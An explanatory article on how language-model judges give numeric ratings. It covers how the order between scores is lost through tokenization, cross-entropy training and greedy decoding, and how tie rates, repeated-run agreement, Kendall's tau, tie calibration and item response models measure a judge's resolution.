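# Numeric ratings from language-model judges: how the order between scores is lost as tokens, and how to recover it

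## How a rating becomes a token and where its order is lost

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next fragment is and adding one fragment after another. Developers also use these models to grade text. They give the model an answer, a summary or a translation with instructions for marking it, and the model writes a verdict, often a number such as 4 out of 5. This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and the model is called a judge. The model produces the rating as it produces any other word, and neither the usual training nor the usual way of choosing the output treats 4 as closer to 5 than to 1.

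Public leaderboards rank models by judge verdicts, a practice that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto standard for subjective evaluation at scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N answers to one question and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Developers can also use the scores as rewards to train the model that wrote the answers. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lists safety alignment as a use. Reward models are similar to judges, and *JudgeStealer* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that learns from preference data to output a number directly. A reward model's criteria come from its training data, whereas a judge takes its criteria from the prompt, so one judge can serve many tasks, though its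 verdicts may shift with the prompt's wording.

Judges work in two main formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates each answer on its own. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie. In a typical pointwise template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives its reasoning and then an integer rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* uses a scale from 0 to 100 and forbids any explanation. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as central to preference collection, and pointwise scoring as the format for cases where the absolute level matters, such as marking a student's solution against a rubric. Katoch and colleagues point out that a comparison can establish that one answer beats another, but not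 that both are bad. A pairwise verdict contains no rating, so the loss of order between ratings is mainly a problem of pointwise scoring.

### From prompt to printed digit

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reproduces the prompt used with 17 open-weight judges. The judge has to rate a news summary with an integer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The prompt gives one dimension (coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance) and its criterion, followed by the full source article and the summary. After an instruction to reply with only one number, the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". The rating depends on what the model computes for the position after that colon.

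Before the model can process the prompt, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. These are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and they can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. From the sequence of tokens the model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary, the logit, which is higher the better that entry fits as the next token. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total,

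$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Suppose a judge's logits for the tokens "1" to "5" are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 3.5. Softmax over these five tokens gives probabilities of about 0.01, 0.02, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.30. These probabilities are the score distribution, and the token the judge outputs is the score token. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compute the distribution this way in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, using the five logits at the first position after the prompt.

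Software usually reports the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability. It is 0 for a certain token and grows more negative as the token becomes less likely. For the "4" above, it is about −0.71. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) extract the log-probabilities of all the rating tokens at the score position and use them to describe how sure the judge is.

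The model must still output a single token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable one, here "4", which is called the mode score. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* used deterministic decoding, then a parser that searched the output for the first valid integer from 1 to 5, with one retry if it found none. The character "4" becomes a number that one can subtract or average only in that parser, which is ordinary code outside the model.

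If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the steps are the same, but the score comes later in the output. The score probabilities then depend on the reasoning the model wrote, so another run with different reasoning can give a different distribution.

### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

The information in a number depends on the rule used to assign it. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His 1946 paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

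On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. Any two players could swap, and the only sensible "average" is the mode, the most frequent label. An ordinal scale adds rank. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any relabelling that keeps the order does no harm and the median becomes meaningful. On an interval scale equal numerical gaps stand for equal differences, as with degrees Celsius. One may change the unit and the zero point, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit, but nothing else, and in return the mean is legitimate. (Stevens's remaining type, the ratio scale, has a true zero as well, which ratings of quality rarely claim.)

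A rating on a scale from "very poor" to "excellent" is ordinal, which means that 4 is better than 3 but the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, use the example of a six-point fluency scale, where nobody has shown that "very disfluent" and "disfluent" are as far apart as "slightly disfluent" and "slightly fluent".

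A judge's rating is ordinal, but training and decoding commonly treat it as nominal, which discards the order between scores. Averaging treats it as interval, which assumes equal spacing that the scores may not have.

### Cross-entropy training

Language models are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.916. *DEL* (2026) describes cross-entropy as the dominant objective across the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It is also common in the further training of specialised judges, and Zhang and colleagues cite Prometheus 1 and 2, two models built for grading, as examples.

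The formula contains only the probability of the correct token. Take an answer whose correct score is 4, and two predictions for it.

| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Probability of 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probability of 4 (correct) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of 5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Expected absolute error | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The expected absolute error is the average distance from the correct score, with each rating weighted by its probability. For A, which spreads its probability over neighbouring scores, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. For B, which puts most of its probability on rating a good answer very poor, it is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Cross-entropy gives both predictions the same loss, even though B's expected error is three times as large.

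The corrections that follow from the loss also ignore how far a wrong score is from the correct one. Training lowers the logit of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model gave it, and raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 1. In both predictions, the "4" receives an upward push of 0.6. In B, the "1" receives a downward push of 0.6, and the "5" would have received the same push if B had put that probability on 5 instead. *Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2024) uses Stevens's terms to say that cross-entropy assumes a nominal scale. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) describes the same problem in image scoring, where a 1 and a 9 incur equal loss when the target is 2.

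Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a full answer and receives a reward for it, does not by itself preserve the order between scores. Zhang and colleagues note that the common reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise gives a 4 no more credit than a 1 when the true rating is 5. Distance-aware losses and rewards are meant to fix this.

A model can still learn the order of scores from its training data, even when the loss ignores the distance between them. Suppose that raters gave answers of a certain kind a 4 in 60 percent of cases, and a 3 or a 5 in 20 percent each. The average cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns exactly these probabilities, so training teaches it that 3 and 5 are plausible alternatives to 4 and that 1 is not. *Next Token Is Enough* (2025), a work on image scoring, uses this tendency to monitor training, since in a well-trained model the digits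 next to the correct one keep high probabilities, such as 2 and 4 when the label is 3.

Experiments on regression, the prediction of numerical values, confirm that a model can learn the order of numbers from data. In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) used plain cross-entropy to train a small network to write numbers digit by digit from a representation of the input. It performed about as well as a numeric output layer, also known as a regression head, which turns the internal state into a number without writing a token. They expect the digit-writing network to need more data, since it has to learn the distances between numbers that are built into a numeric layer. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) compared the two designs at equal depth on predicting the performance of 512 neural-network architectures. The version that wrote tokens reached a Spearman correlation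 of 0.800, where 1 means that the predicted and actual rankings are identical. The numeric layer reached 0.717 with rescaled targets and 0.478 without. These networks were built for the task and trained on many examples of the quantity they predicted. A general chat model given a new rubric has had no such training on that rubric's scale, so the results show that order can be learned with cross-entropy, but not whether a given judge has learned it.

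Researchers can also fit a probe, a simple predictor, to a model's internal numbers to test what information they contain. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) fitted probes to the vectors that models use to represent the integers from 0 to 999 and recovered the integers' values. The same probes failed on random and shuffled vectors, so the information came from the representations.

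Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had just read a question comparing numbers in different notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. A linear probe on the internal state picked the larger number more than 90 percent of the time, while the models' written answers were right 50 to 70 percent of the time. When both numbers had the same notation, the models compared them perfectly. A judge can therefore probably compare 5 and 4 correctly. It is less clear whether it connects the quality of a text to that order, and whether the score it writes preserves the connection. Haldar and colleagues have direct evidence on this from two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, which they used to judge news summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion, probes on the internal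 state agreed with expert ratings better than the reported scores did. However, the probes were trained on expert ratings, so their success does not establish that the judge uses the same information when it writes its score.

### Keeping only the most probable token

Greedy decoding reduces the score distribution to its most probable digit, which can hide the order between two answers. Suppose a judge gives one answer a probability of 0.51 for 4 and 0.49 for 5, and a second answer 0.49 for 3 and 0.51 for 4. Both get a printed score of 4, although their expected scores (the average of the allowed ratings, weighted by their probabilities) are 4.49 and 3.51. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate small differences. If 0.02 of the first answer's probability moves from 4 to 5, its printed score rises from 4 to 5.

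Song and Bahri recall the standard result that, if the probabilities are accurate, the mode minimises the chance of missing the exact value, the median minimises the expected absolute error, and the mean minimises the expected squared error. Greedy decoding, which picks the mode, therefore suits a task in which every miss is equally bad, as when the scale is treated as nominal. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36 for the scores 3, 4 and 5, the mode is 5, the median is 4 and the mean is 4.06.

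Greedy decoding discards more information for some judges than for others. Kumar and colleagues observe that a printed 4 out of 5 may reflect confidence or considerable doubt, and the user cannot tell which. They tested three judges that grade answers about images. The most probable rating had a probability above 0.99 in 25.6 percent of cases for LLaVA-Critic-7B, 43 percent for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and 83 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's expected score would therefore usually lie very close to the mode, but the small probabilities of its other ratings were still informative. When Kumar and colleagues used the five log-probabilities to predict a range for the human rating, Gemini's ranges were the narrowest of the three, although they still covered about 70 percent of the scale.

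### Numbers that span several tokens

On a scale from 1 to 5, every rating is a single digit, which common tokenizers encode as one token. A rating of 10 may take two tokens. Zausinger and colleagues list Llama 2, DeepSeek-V2 and PaLM among the models that split numbers into single digits, and Llama 3 and T5 among those with tokens for longer numbers. With the same prompt, a rating of 10 can therefore be one token from one judge and two from another.

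On a 1–10 scale, the lowest and highest ratings begin with the same token if the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.5 at the first position and, after a "1", gives "0" a probability of 0.9 at the second. The rating 10 then has a probability of 0.45 and the rating 1 has a probability of 0.05. Anyone who reads only the first position will record a probability of 0.5 for the rating 1, although 0.45 of that belongs to the rating 10.

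Training suffers as well, because cross-entropy adds up one term per token and gives each the same weight. If the label is 50, assigning a probability of 0.1 to the correct digit adds 2.303 to the loss, whether it is the tens digit or the units digit. But a wrong tens digit can move the rating by 40 points, while a wrong units digit can move it by nine at most. *Next Token Is Enough* describes cases in which the predicted number is further from the label but the loss is smaller.

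Distance penalties on single tokens do not fully repair this. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) give an example where the target is 100. The predictions 101 and 200 each differ from it by one token, so a digit-by-digit penalty treats both as off by 1. They argue for a training signal that depends on the completed number. This problem does not arise for a judge on a 1–5 scale, which is one practical advantage of short scales.

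### Averaging as if the steps were equal

Averaging ratings can mislead even when each rating is faithful. Suppose system X is rated 4 and 4, and system Y is rated 2 and 5. X has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. But if the step from good to excellent is much larger than the others, so that the top category should count as 9 instead of 5, Y has the higher average, 5.5 to 4. The order of the categories is the same in both cases. Ordinal ratings give only that order, so they don't determine which set of values is right.

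The expected score also assumes that the labels 1 to 5 are evenly spaced, because it averages them within a single answer. It recovers information that the mode discards, but it can mislead if the spacing is uneven.

Stevens thought such averages were strictly improper, and wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal, but he did not rule them out because they often led to useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his categories to choose statistical methods at all, and argue that doing so ignores decades of development in data analysis.

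Treating ratings as evenly spaced has measurable consequences. Howcroft and Rieser took the typical variability of human ratings of generated text from several existing datasets and simulated experiments in which one system was truly better than another. A statistical model that respected the ordinal scale found the difference more often than one that assumed equal steps, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the other did with 100. Their ratings came from people, but the same arithmetic applies to ratings from a language-model judge. Katoch and colleagues say leaderboards make this error, and warn that it can reverse the apparent order of two systems no matter how much data one collects. According to Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, there is no sure way to detect the distortion while still treating the ratings as evenly spaced.

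But Y could overtake X only because it had more ratings both at the very top and near the bottom. If, at every level of the scale, one system has at least as large a share of its ratings at or above that level as the other, its average will be at least as high under any spacing that keeps the order. Comparing those shares takes a minute and shows which rankings depend on the spacing.

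## Measuring ties, clustering and the smallest difference a judge detects

Four checks that need no access to the model's internals show how finely a judge grades: a histogram of its scores, the tie rate, its agreement with itself when it regrades the same answers, and its scores on pairs whose difference in quality is already known.

A poor result can have several causes, each with a different remedy. If the judge is noisy, one answer gets different scores on different runs, and averaging helps. If its output is coarse, it can distinguish two answers but writes the same number for both, and a finer way of requesting or reading the score helps. If it cannot distinguish the answers, neither remedy works, and one needs a better judge or rubric.

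### The histogram and the tie rate

Suppose a judge has rated a few hundred answers from 1 to 5, and the shares of the five scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.25. The histogram shows strong score clustering, with 85 percent of the ratings at 4 or 5. The tie rate follows from the same shares. Draw two ratings independently. Both are a 4 with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. They can also tie on any other score, so the probabilities add up:

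$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_k p_k^2 = 0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.0625 \approx 0.43.$$

A judge that used all five scores equally often would tie on 0.20 of pairs, the lowest rate possible with five scores. In general, *K* equally used scores give a tie rate of 1/*K*, so the inverse of the tie rate is an effective number of levels. This judge's tie rate is 0.434, which gives 1/0.434, or about 2.3 effective levels.

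In a small sample, the tie rate should exclude each answer's pairing with itself. If *n* answers include *n*ₖ with score *k*, the tie rate is the sum of *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) over all scores *k*, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). For 100 answers in the proportions above, this gives 0.428.

The effective number of levels can be far below the nominal number. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) rate the same 15,406 responses in several formats with greedy decoding. The scale from 1 to 5 had 3.3 to 4.2 effective levels, depending on the judge. The scale from 0 to 100 has 101 values, of which the judges used 33 to 37, but it had only 7.0 to 9.9 effective levels. Counting distinct values is a poor substitute for the tie rate, because a value that appears twice counts as much as one that appears thousands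 of times. The count also depends on the sample size. With only a third of the responses, the number of distinct values fell from 37 to about 28, while the effective number of levels hardly changed.

The formula applies to two answers drawn at random from the whole pool. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, which tend to be closer in quality, so it is better to count ties within prompts directly. On the 0–100 scale, 10 to 14 percent of random pairs tied, but the top score was tied in 40 to 47 percent of prompts. Part of that gap arises because each prompt had about four answers, which gives more chances of a tie than a single pair.

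Scores may cluster because the answers really are similar, so checking whether the judge is at fault requires answers that differ in quality. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They had 12 judges rate every answer separately on 1–5 and 1–10 scales. The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10. But the rejected answers scored only slightly lower, and two of the strongest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave them averages between 7 and 8.

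### Separating ties from errors

Girrbach and colleagues also compared each judge's scores with GPT-4's preferences, using two measures. Strict agreement counts a pair as right only if the preferred answer scored higher. Lenient agreement also accepts ties. Lenient minus strict agreement is therefore the tie rate, and 100 percent minus lenient agreement is the error rate.

On the 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B had 50.1 percent strict agreement and 92.6 percent lenient agreement, so it tied 42.5 percent of pairs and ranked 7.4 percent in the wrong order. On the 1–10 scale, strict agreement was 61.2 percent and lenient agreement 88.3 percent, so ties fell to 27.1 percent and errors rose to 11.7 percent. The table compares these results with those of a weaker judge, InternLM2.5 20B. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

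| Judge and scale | Right (%) | Tied (%) | Wrong (%) | Right when it decides (%) | Right if a coin breaks ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 | 87.1 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 84.0 | 74.8 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

On the longer scale, Llama tied fewer pairs but ranked a smaller share of the untied pairs correctly. The same happened with all 12 judges. This would be expected if the pairs that tie on the short scale are the closest ones, which are also the hardest to rank.

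Whether the longer scale helped depends on how the judge ranked the pairs it no longer tied. For Llama, the share of tied pairs fell by 15.4 points, while correct rankings rose by 11.1 points and errors by 4.3. On balance, about 72 percent of the newly decided pairs were ranked correctly, so many of Llama's ties came from coarse output. For InternLM, ties fell by 35.2 points, but correct rankings rose by 17.4 points and errors by 17.8. Its new rankings were wrong about as often as right, which suggests that it could not distinguish those answers. The tie rate alone would be misleading here, because it fell the most for InternLM.

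GPT-4's preferences are themselves a model's output, so "wrong" here means only that the judge disagreed with GPT-4.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Researchers can measure a judge's noise by having it grade the same answers several times with the same prompt and settings. Girrbach and colleagues drew ten ratings per answer at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.) The most consistent judges, among them Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their own most frequent score in 70 to 80 percent of runs. Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B did so in 40 to 50 percent.

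These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the scores would match by chance, which the sum of squared shares also gives. The judge with the histogram above would match itself on 43 percent of answers even if its scores were shuffled at random. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If one of two labels makes up 95 percent of each of two unrelated sets of verdicts, the sets agree 90.5 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance.

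They therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}.$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. If the example judge repeats its score on 75 percent of answers, alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.566, or about 0.56. This version treats all disagreements alike. The ordinal version is better for ratings because it counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

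Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each. When the models labelled summaries as factually consistent or not, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations in which the judge picks the better of two models, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. On 1–5 ratings of summaries, alpha depended strongly on the criterion and was very low for fluency.

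A majority vote over the three runs raised the judges' balanced accuracy on the consistency labels by 1.2 to 2.5 points compared with a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn that switching off sampling hurts performance, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy without sampling was only 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, which is no more than one standard deviation between runs. Switching off sampling does, however, lose the gain from voting.

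An average can also hide how much the noise varies between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict, averaged 13.6 percent, but the medians were 4 and 6 percent. About a third of the tasks produced no flips, while 28 percent had flip rates above 20 percent. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95 percent probability. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and randomised the order of the answers, so these figures describe close calls and mix position bias with sampling noise.

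Setting the temperature to zero removes much of this variation but not all of it. Providers process requests in batches and on different hardware, which introduces tiny numerical differences that can change which token is most probable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature zero through one cloud platform. The variation in verdicts per item ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku to between 5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it reached about 40 percent on close calls. Variation also depends on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), about 90 percent of structured physics questions received the same mark on all five runs at temperature zero, compared with only about 10 percent of essays marked out of 20 by DeepSeek-V3.2.

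A benchmark's total score can stay steady while individual verdicts change. Arena-Hard ranks chat models by a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning the benchmark's judge unchanged moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2 percent of prompts. A steady total is enough to compare two models, but not to decide which individual answers to keep.

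A judge's scores can be consistent between runs and still be wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the physics essays in much the same order each time, but its ranking was almost unrelated to the human one, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.26. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring with 11 judges, attributes 38 to 100 percent of the variation between runs to the sampling temperature. The judges' severity (how strict they were on average) barely changed with temperature. Averaging repeated runs therefore reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge's tendency to score too high or too low.

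### Pairs with a known difference

The most direct test of resolution uses pairs whose difference is known in advance, and the simplest such difference is zero. Gondara and colleagues had their judges compare 4,000 responses with identical copies. DeepSeek called a tie in 95.8 percent of cases and Qwen in 99.6 percent. Nemotron did so in only 42.3 percent and usually preferred the copy shown first. Its low tie rate came from position bias, so a low tie rate alone doesn't show that a judge can detect small differences.

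To estimate the smallest difference a judge detects, one can damage a good answer in known steps, for example by deleting part of an argument or inserting a factual error. The smallest damage for which the judge ranks the damaged answer below the original in, say, nine cases out of ten is an estimate of its resolution for that kind of flaw. The test also needs control edits that should not change the score, such as a neutral rewording, because otherwise a judge that lowers the score after any edit would pass.

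Current judges do much better on the controls, which are irrelevant edits, than on edits that should change the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) set a threshold for each of seven judges so that it kept its verdict on at least 90 percent of irrelevant edits. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5 percent of those edits on average, but detected only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed the verdict. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1 percent. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would score 100 percent on the irrelevant edits and zero on the others, so a high score on irrelevant edits means little by itself.

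Some tasks have an objective measure of quality, which makes it easy to test many pairs. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML and score its own attempts from 0 to 100 without seeing the correct table. The TEDS formula measures how closely each attempt matches the correct table, from 0 to 1. Among pairs of attempts whose TEDS values differed by at least 0.05, the judge gave equal scores to 42.2 percent on one dataset and 23.6 percent on the other.

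Some judges could not rank the tables, and coarse output does not explain why. They tied on as few as 6.4 percent of differing pairs, but their rankings had almost no correlation with TEDS, or a negative one. Their scores were also noisy. Repeated scoring did not reproduce the rankings, and at temperature zero only 68.6 percent of scores were identical over three runs. By contrast, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that GPT-5 tied often on a 0–100 scale but usually chose correctly when asked to compare the tied answers directly. Its ties therefore came mostly from coarse output.

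Kim's measure relies on TEDS, which depends on the dataset's conventions, and some of the judge's apparent errors were reasonable preferences for a different HTML layout. A known difference used to test a judge should also matter to a human grader.

### Kendall's tau and tie calibration

Researchers often summarise a judge's agreement with human raters in a single correlation. For rankings the usual choice is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of answers. A pair is concordant if the judge and the humans rank it the same way, and discordant if they rank it in opposite ways. The simplest version, tau-a, subtracts the number of discordant pairs from the number of concordant ones and divides by the number of all pairs. The common version, tau-b, divides by something smaller when there are ties:

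$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(\text{pairs the judge does not tie}) \times (\text{pairs the humans do not tie})}}.$$

Because of this smaller divisor, ties lower a judge's score less under tau-b than under tau-a. In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the correct order is a, b, c, and a judge limited to accept-or-reject verdicts accepts a and b and rejects c. Two pairs are concordant and one is tied, so tau-a is 0.67 and tau-b is 0.82. But anyone who wants the best answer has to guess between a and b. In their data, with DeepSeek as the judge, accept-or-reject verdicts had a higher tau-b than scores on the 0–100 scale (0.548 against 0.515) but picked one of the best responses less often (50.5 percent of prompts against 60.7).

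Tau-a is misleading when human raters give tied scores intentionally. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studies this problem in machine translation, where raters often give several translations the same score because none of them contains an error. Suppose the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One judge gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which orders the six pairs that the humans tied. The two judges have almost the same tau-b (0.78 and 0.77), but the second has a higher tau-a (0.60 against 0.47).

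Tau-b is also undefined when all the scores in a group are equal. Researchers often compute it separately for each source sentence and drop the undefined cases from the average, so a judge can raise its average by giving all translations of each difficult sentence the same score. In the 2022 English–German data, tau-b was defined on 773 sentences for the metric MaTESe and on 1,133 for Metric-X. MaTESe ranked higher, but Metric-X did better on the 773 sentences where tau-b was defined for both.

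Deutsch and colleagues instead propose pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the judge either ranks correctly or correctly ties. This measure is always defined. In the example with six translations, it is 0.93 for the first judge and 0.60 for the second.

Pairwise accuracy alone unfairly penalizes judges whose scores have many decimals, because those scores almost never tie exactly. Tie calibration corrects for this by counting two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. It tries every score difference in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest pairwise accuracy. Suppose humans rate three answers 2, 2 and 4, and the judge gives them 0.61, 0.63 and 0.90. The judge gets two of the three pairs right without a threshold and all three with an ε of 0.02. Tie calibration also makes it possible to compare a judge's printed integers with scores computed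 from token probabilities.

The choice of statistic can greatly change a judge's rank. The GEMBA metrics prompt GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a score, and the GPT-4 version gave both translations the same score in 69.6 percent of English–German pairs. It ranked first of 18 metrics by tau-b, sixth by pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, and 15th by an older variant of tau that counts each of the judge's ties as an error.

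The threshold also roughly indicates which score differences to ignore. For GEMBA, it was 4 points with GPT-4 and 15 with GPT-3.5, but it depends on the data used to choose it. When Deutsch and colleagues applied another metric's threshold from one year of Chinese–English data to another year, it fit poorly, probably because 23 percent of the human scores were tied in one year and 41 percent in the other. Thresholds also do not yield a consistent ranking. If the threshold ε is 1, a score of 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, but 1 does not tie with 3.

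Pairwise accuracy also needs a baseline. In the English–German data, the humans tied on 53 percent of pairs, so a judge that gives every translation the same score reaches an accuracy of 0.534. GEMBA with GPT-4 reached 0.573 and the best metric 0.605. The share of human ties the judge reproduces and the share of remaining pairs it ranks correctly are worth reporting separately.

### Discrimination in item-response models

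Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of the students from the properties of the questions. Applied to judges, it separates the quality of the answers from the way the judge uses its scale. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded response model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality θ, and that the probability of a score of *k* or higher is

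$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}.$$

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge gives at least a *k* half of the time. A strict judge has high thresholds. The discrimination α determines how sharply the probability of at least a *k* rises with quality around βₖ. For example, if two answers have qualities of −0.5 and 0.5, and the threshold for a score of 4 or more is 0, a judge with an α of 1 gives them at least a 4 with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. A judge with an α of 4 does so with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The second judge separates the answers much more reliably, though both are equally strict.

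Fitting the model requires several ratings of each answer. Choi and colleagues obtained them from four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but an answer's quality is the same across all four. Choi and colleagues advise against comparing α between judges that use different parts of the scale. A judge that writes only 3, 4 and 5 has two thresholds instead of four, and its α describes only that part of the scale.

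Their main measure of discrimination is therefore marginal reliability, which is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. A value of 0.7, the conventional minimum, means that 30 percent of that sum is measurement error. They tested seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models. All seven reached at least 0.83 when rating the relevance of news summaries, but none exceeded 0.53 on the yes-or-no question of whether a chat reply was understandable.

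Choi and colleagues also measure the gap in estimated quality between the answers that receive the highest and lowest scores, and divide the judge's gap by that of human raters. The ratio was above 1 in almost every case. They interpret this as insensitivity, since the judge needs a larger difference in quality to move from the bottom of its scale to the top. But a judge that rarely uses the extremes would also produce a high ratio, because only exceptionally bad or good answers would receive its lowest or highest scores. One should therefore check the histogram of the judge's scores before drawing conclusions from the ratio.

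These quality estimates don't use human ratings unless someone adds them, so high reliability means only that the judge separates the answers consistently, and it may be separating them by the wrong property. On image evaluation, the seven judges had some of the highest reliabilities in the study (0.80 to 0.96), but on some tasks their quality estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted a related model to its 17 open-weight judges and to eight human raters. Reliability was 0.95 for the judges and 0.86 for the humans, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the comparison used only the larger judges and the expert raters.

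The same work looked at which ratings remained far from the model's prediction after allowing for quality and severity. Factual consistency was hard for the judges, while coherence was hard for the humans. Disagreement among human raters is therefore a poor guide to which ratings will be hard for a judge.

### The smallest difference a set of prompts can show

The checks so far concern single answers or pairs, but developers usually want to know whether one system is better than another on average. The smallest average difference they can detect depends on the number of prompts as well as on the judge. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, work out this difference for a judge that compares two systems' answers and sees each pair in both orders.

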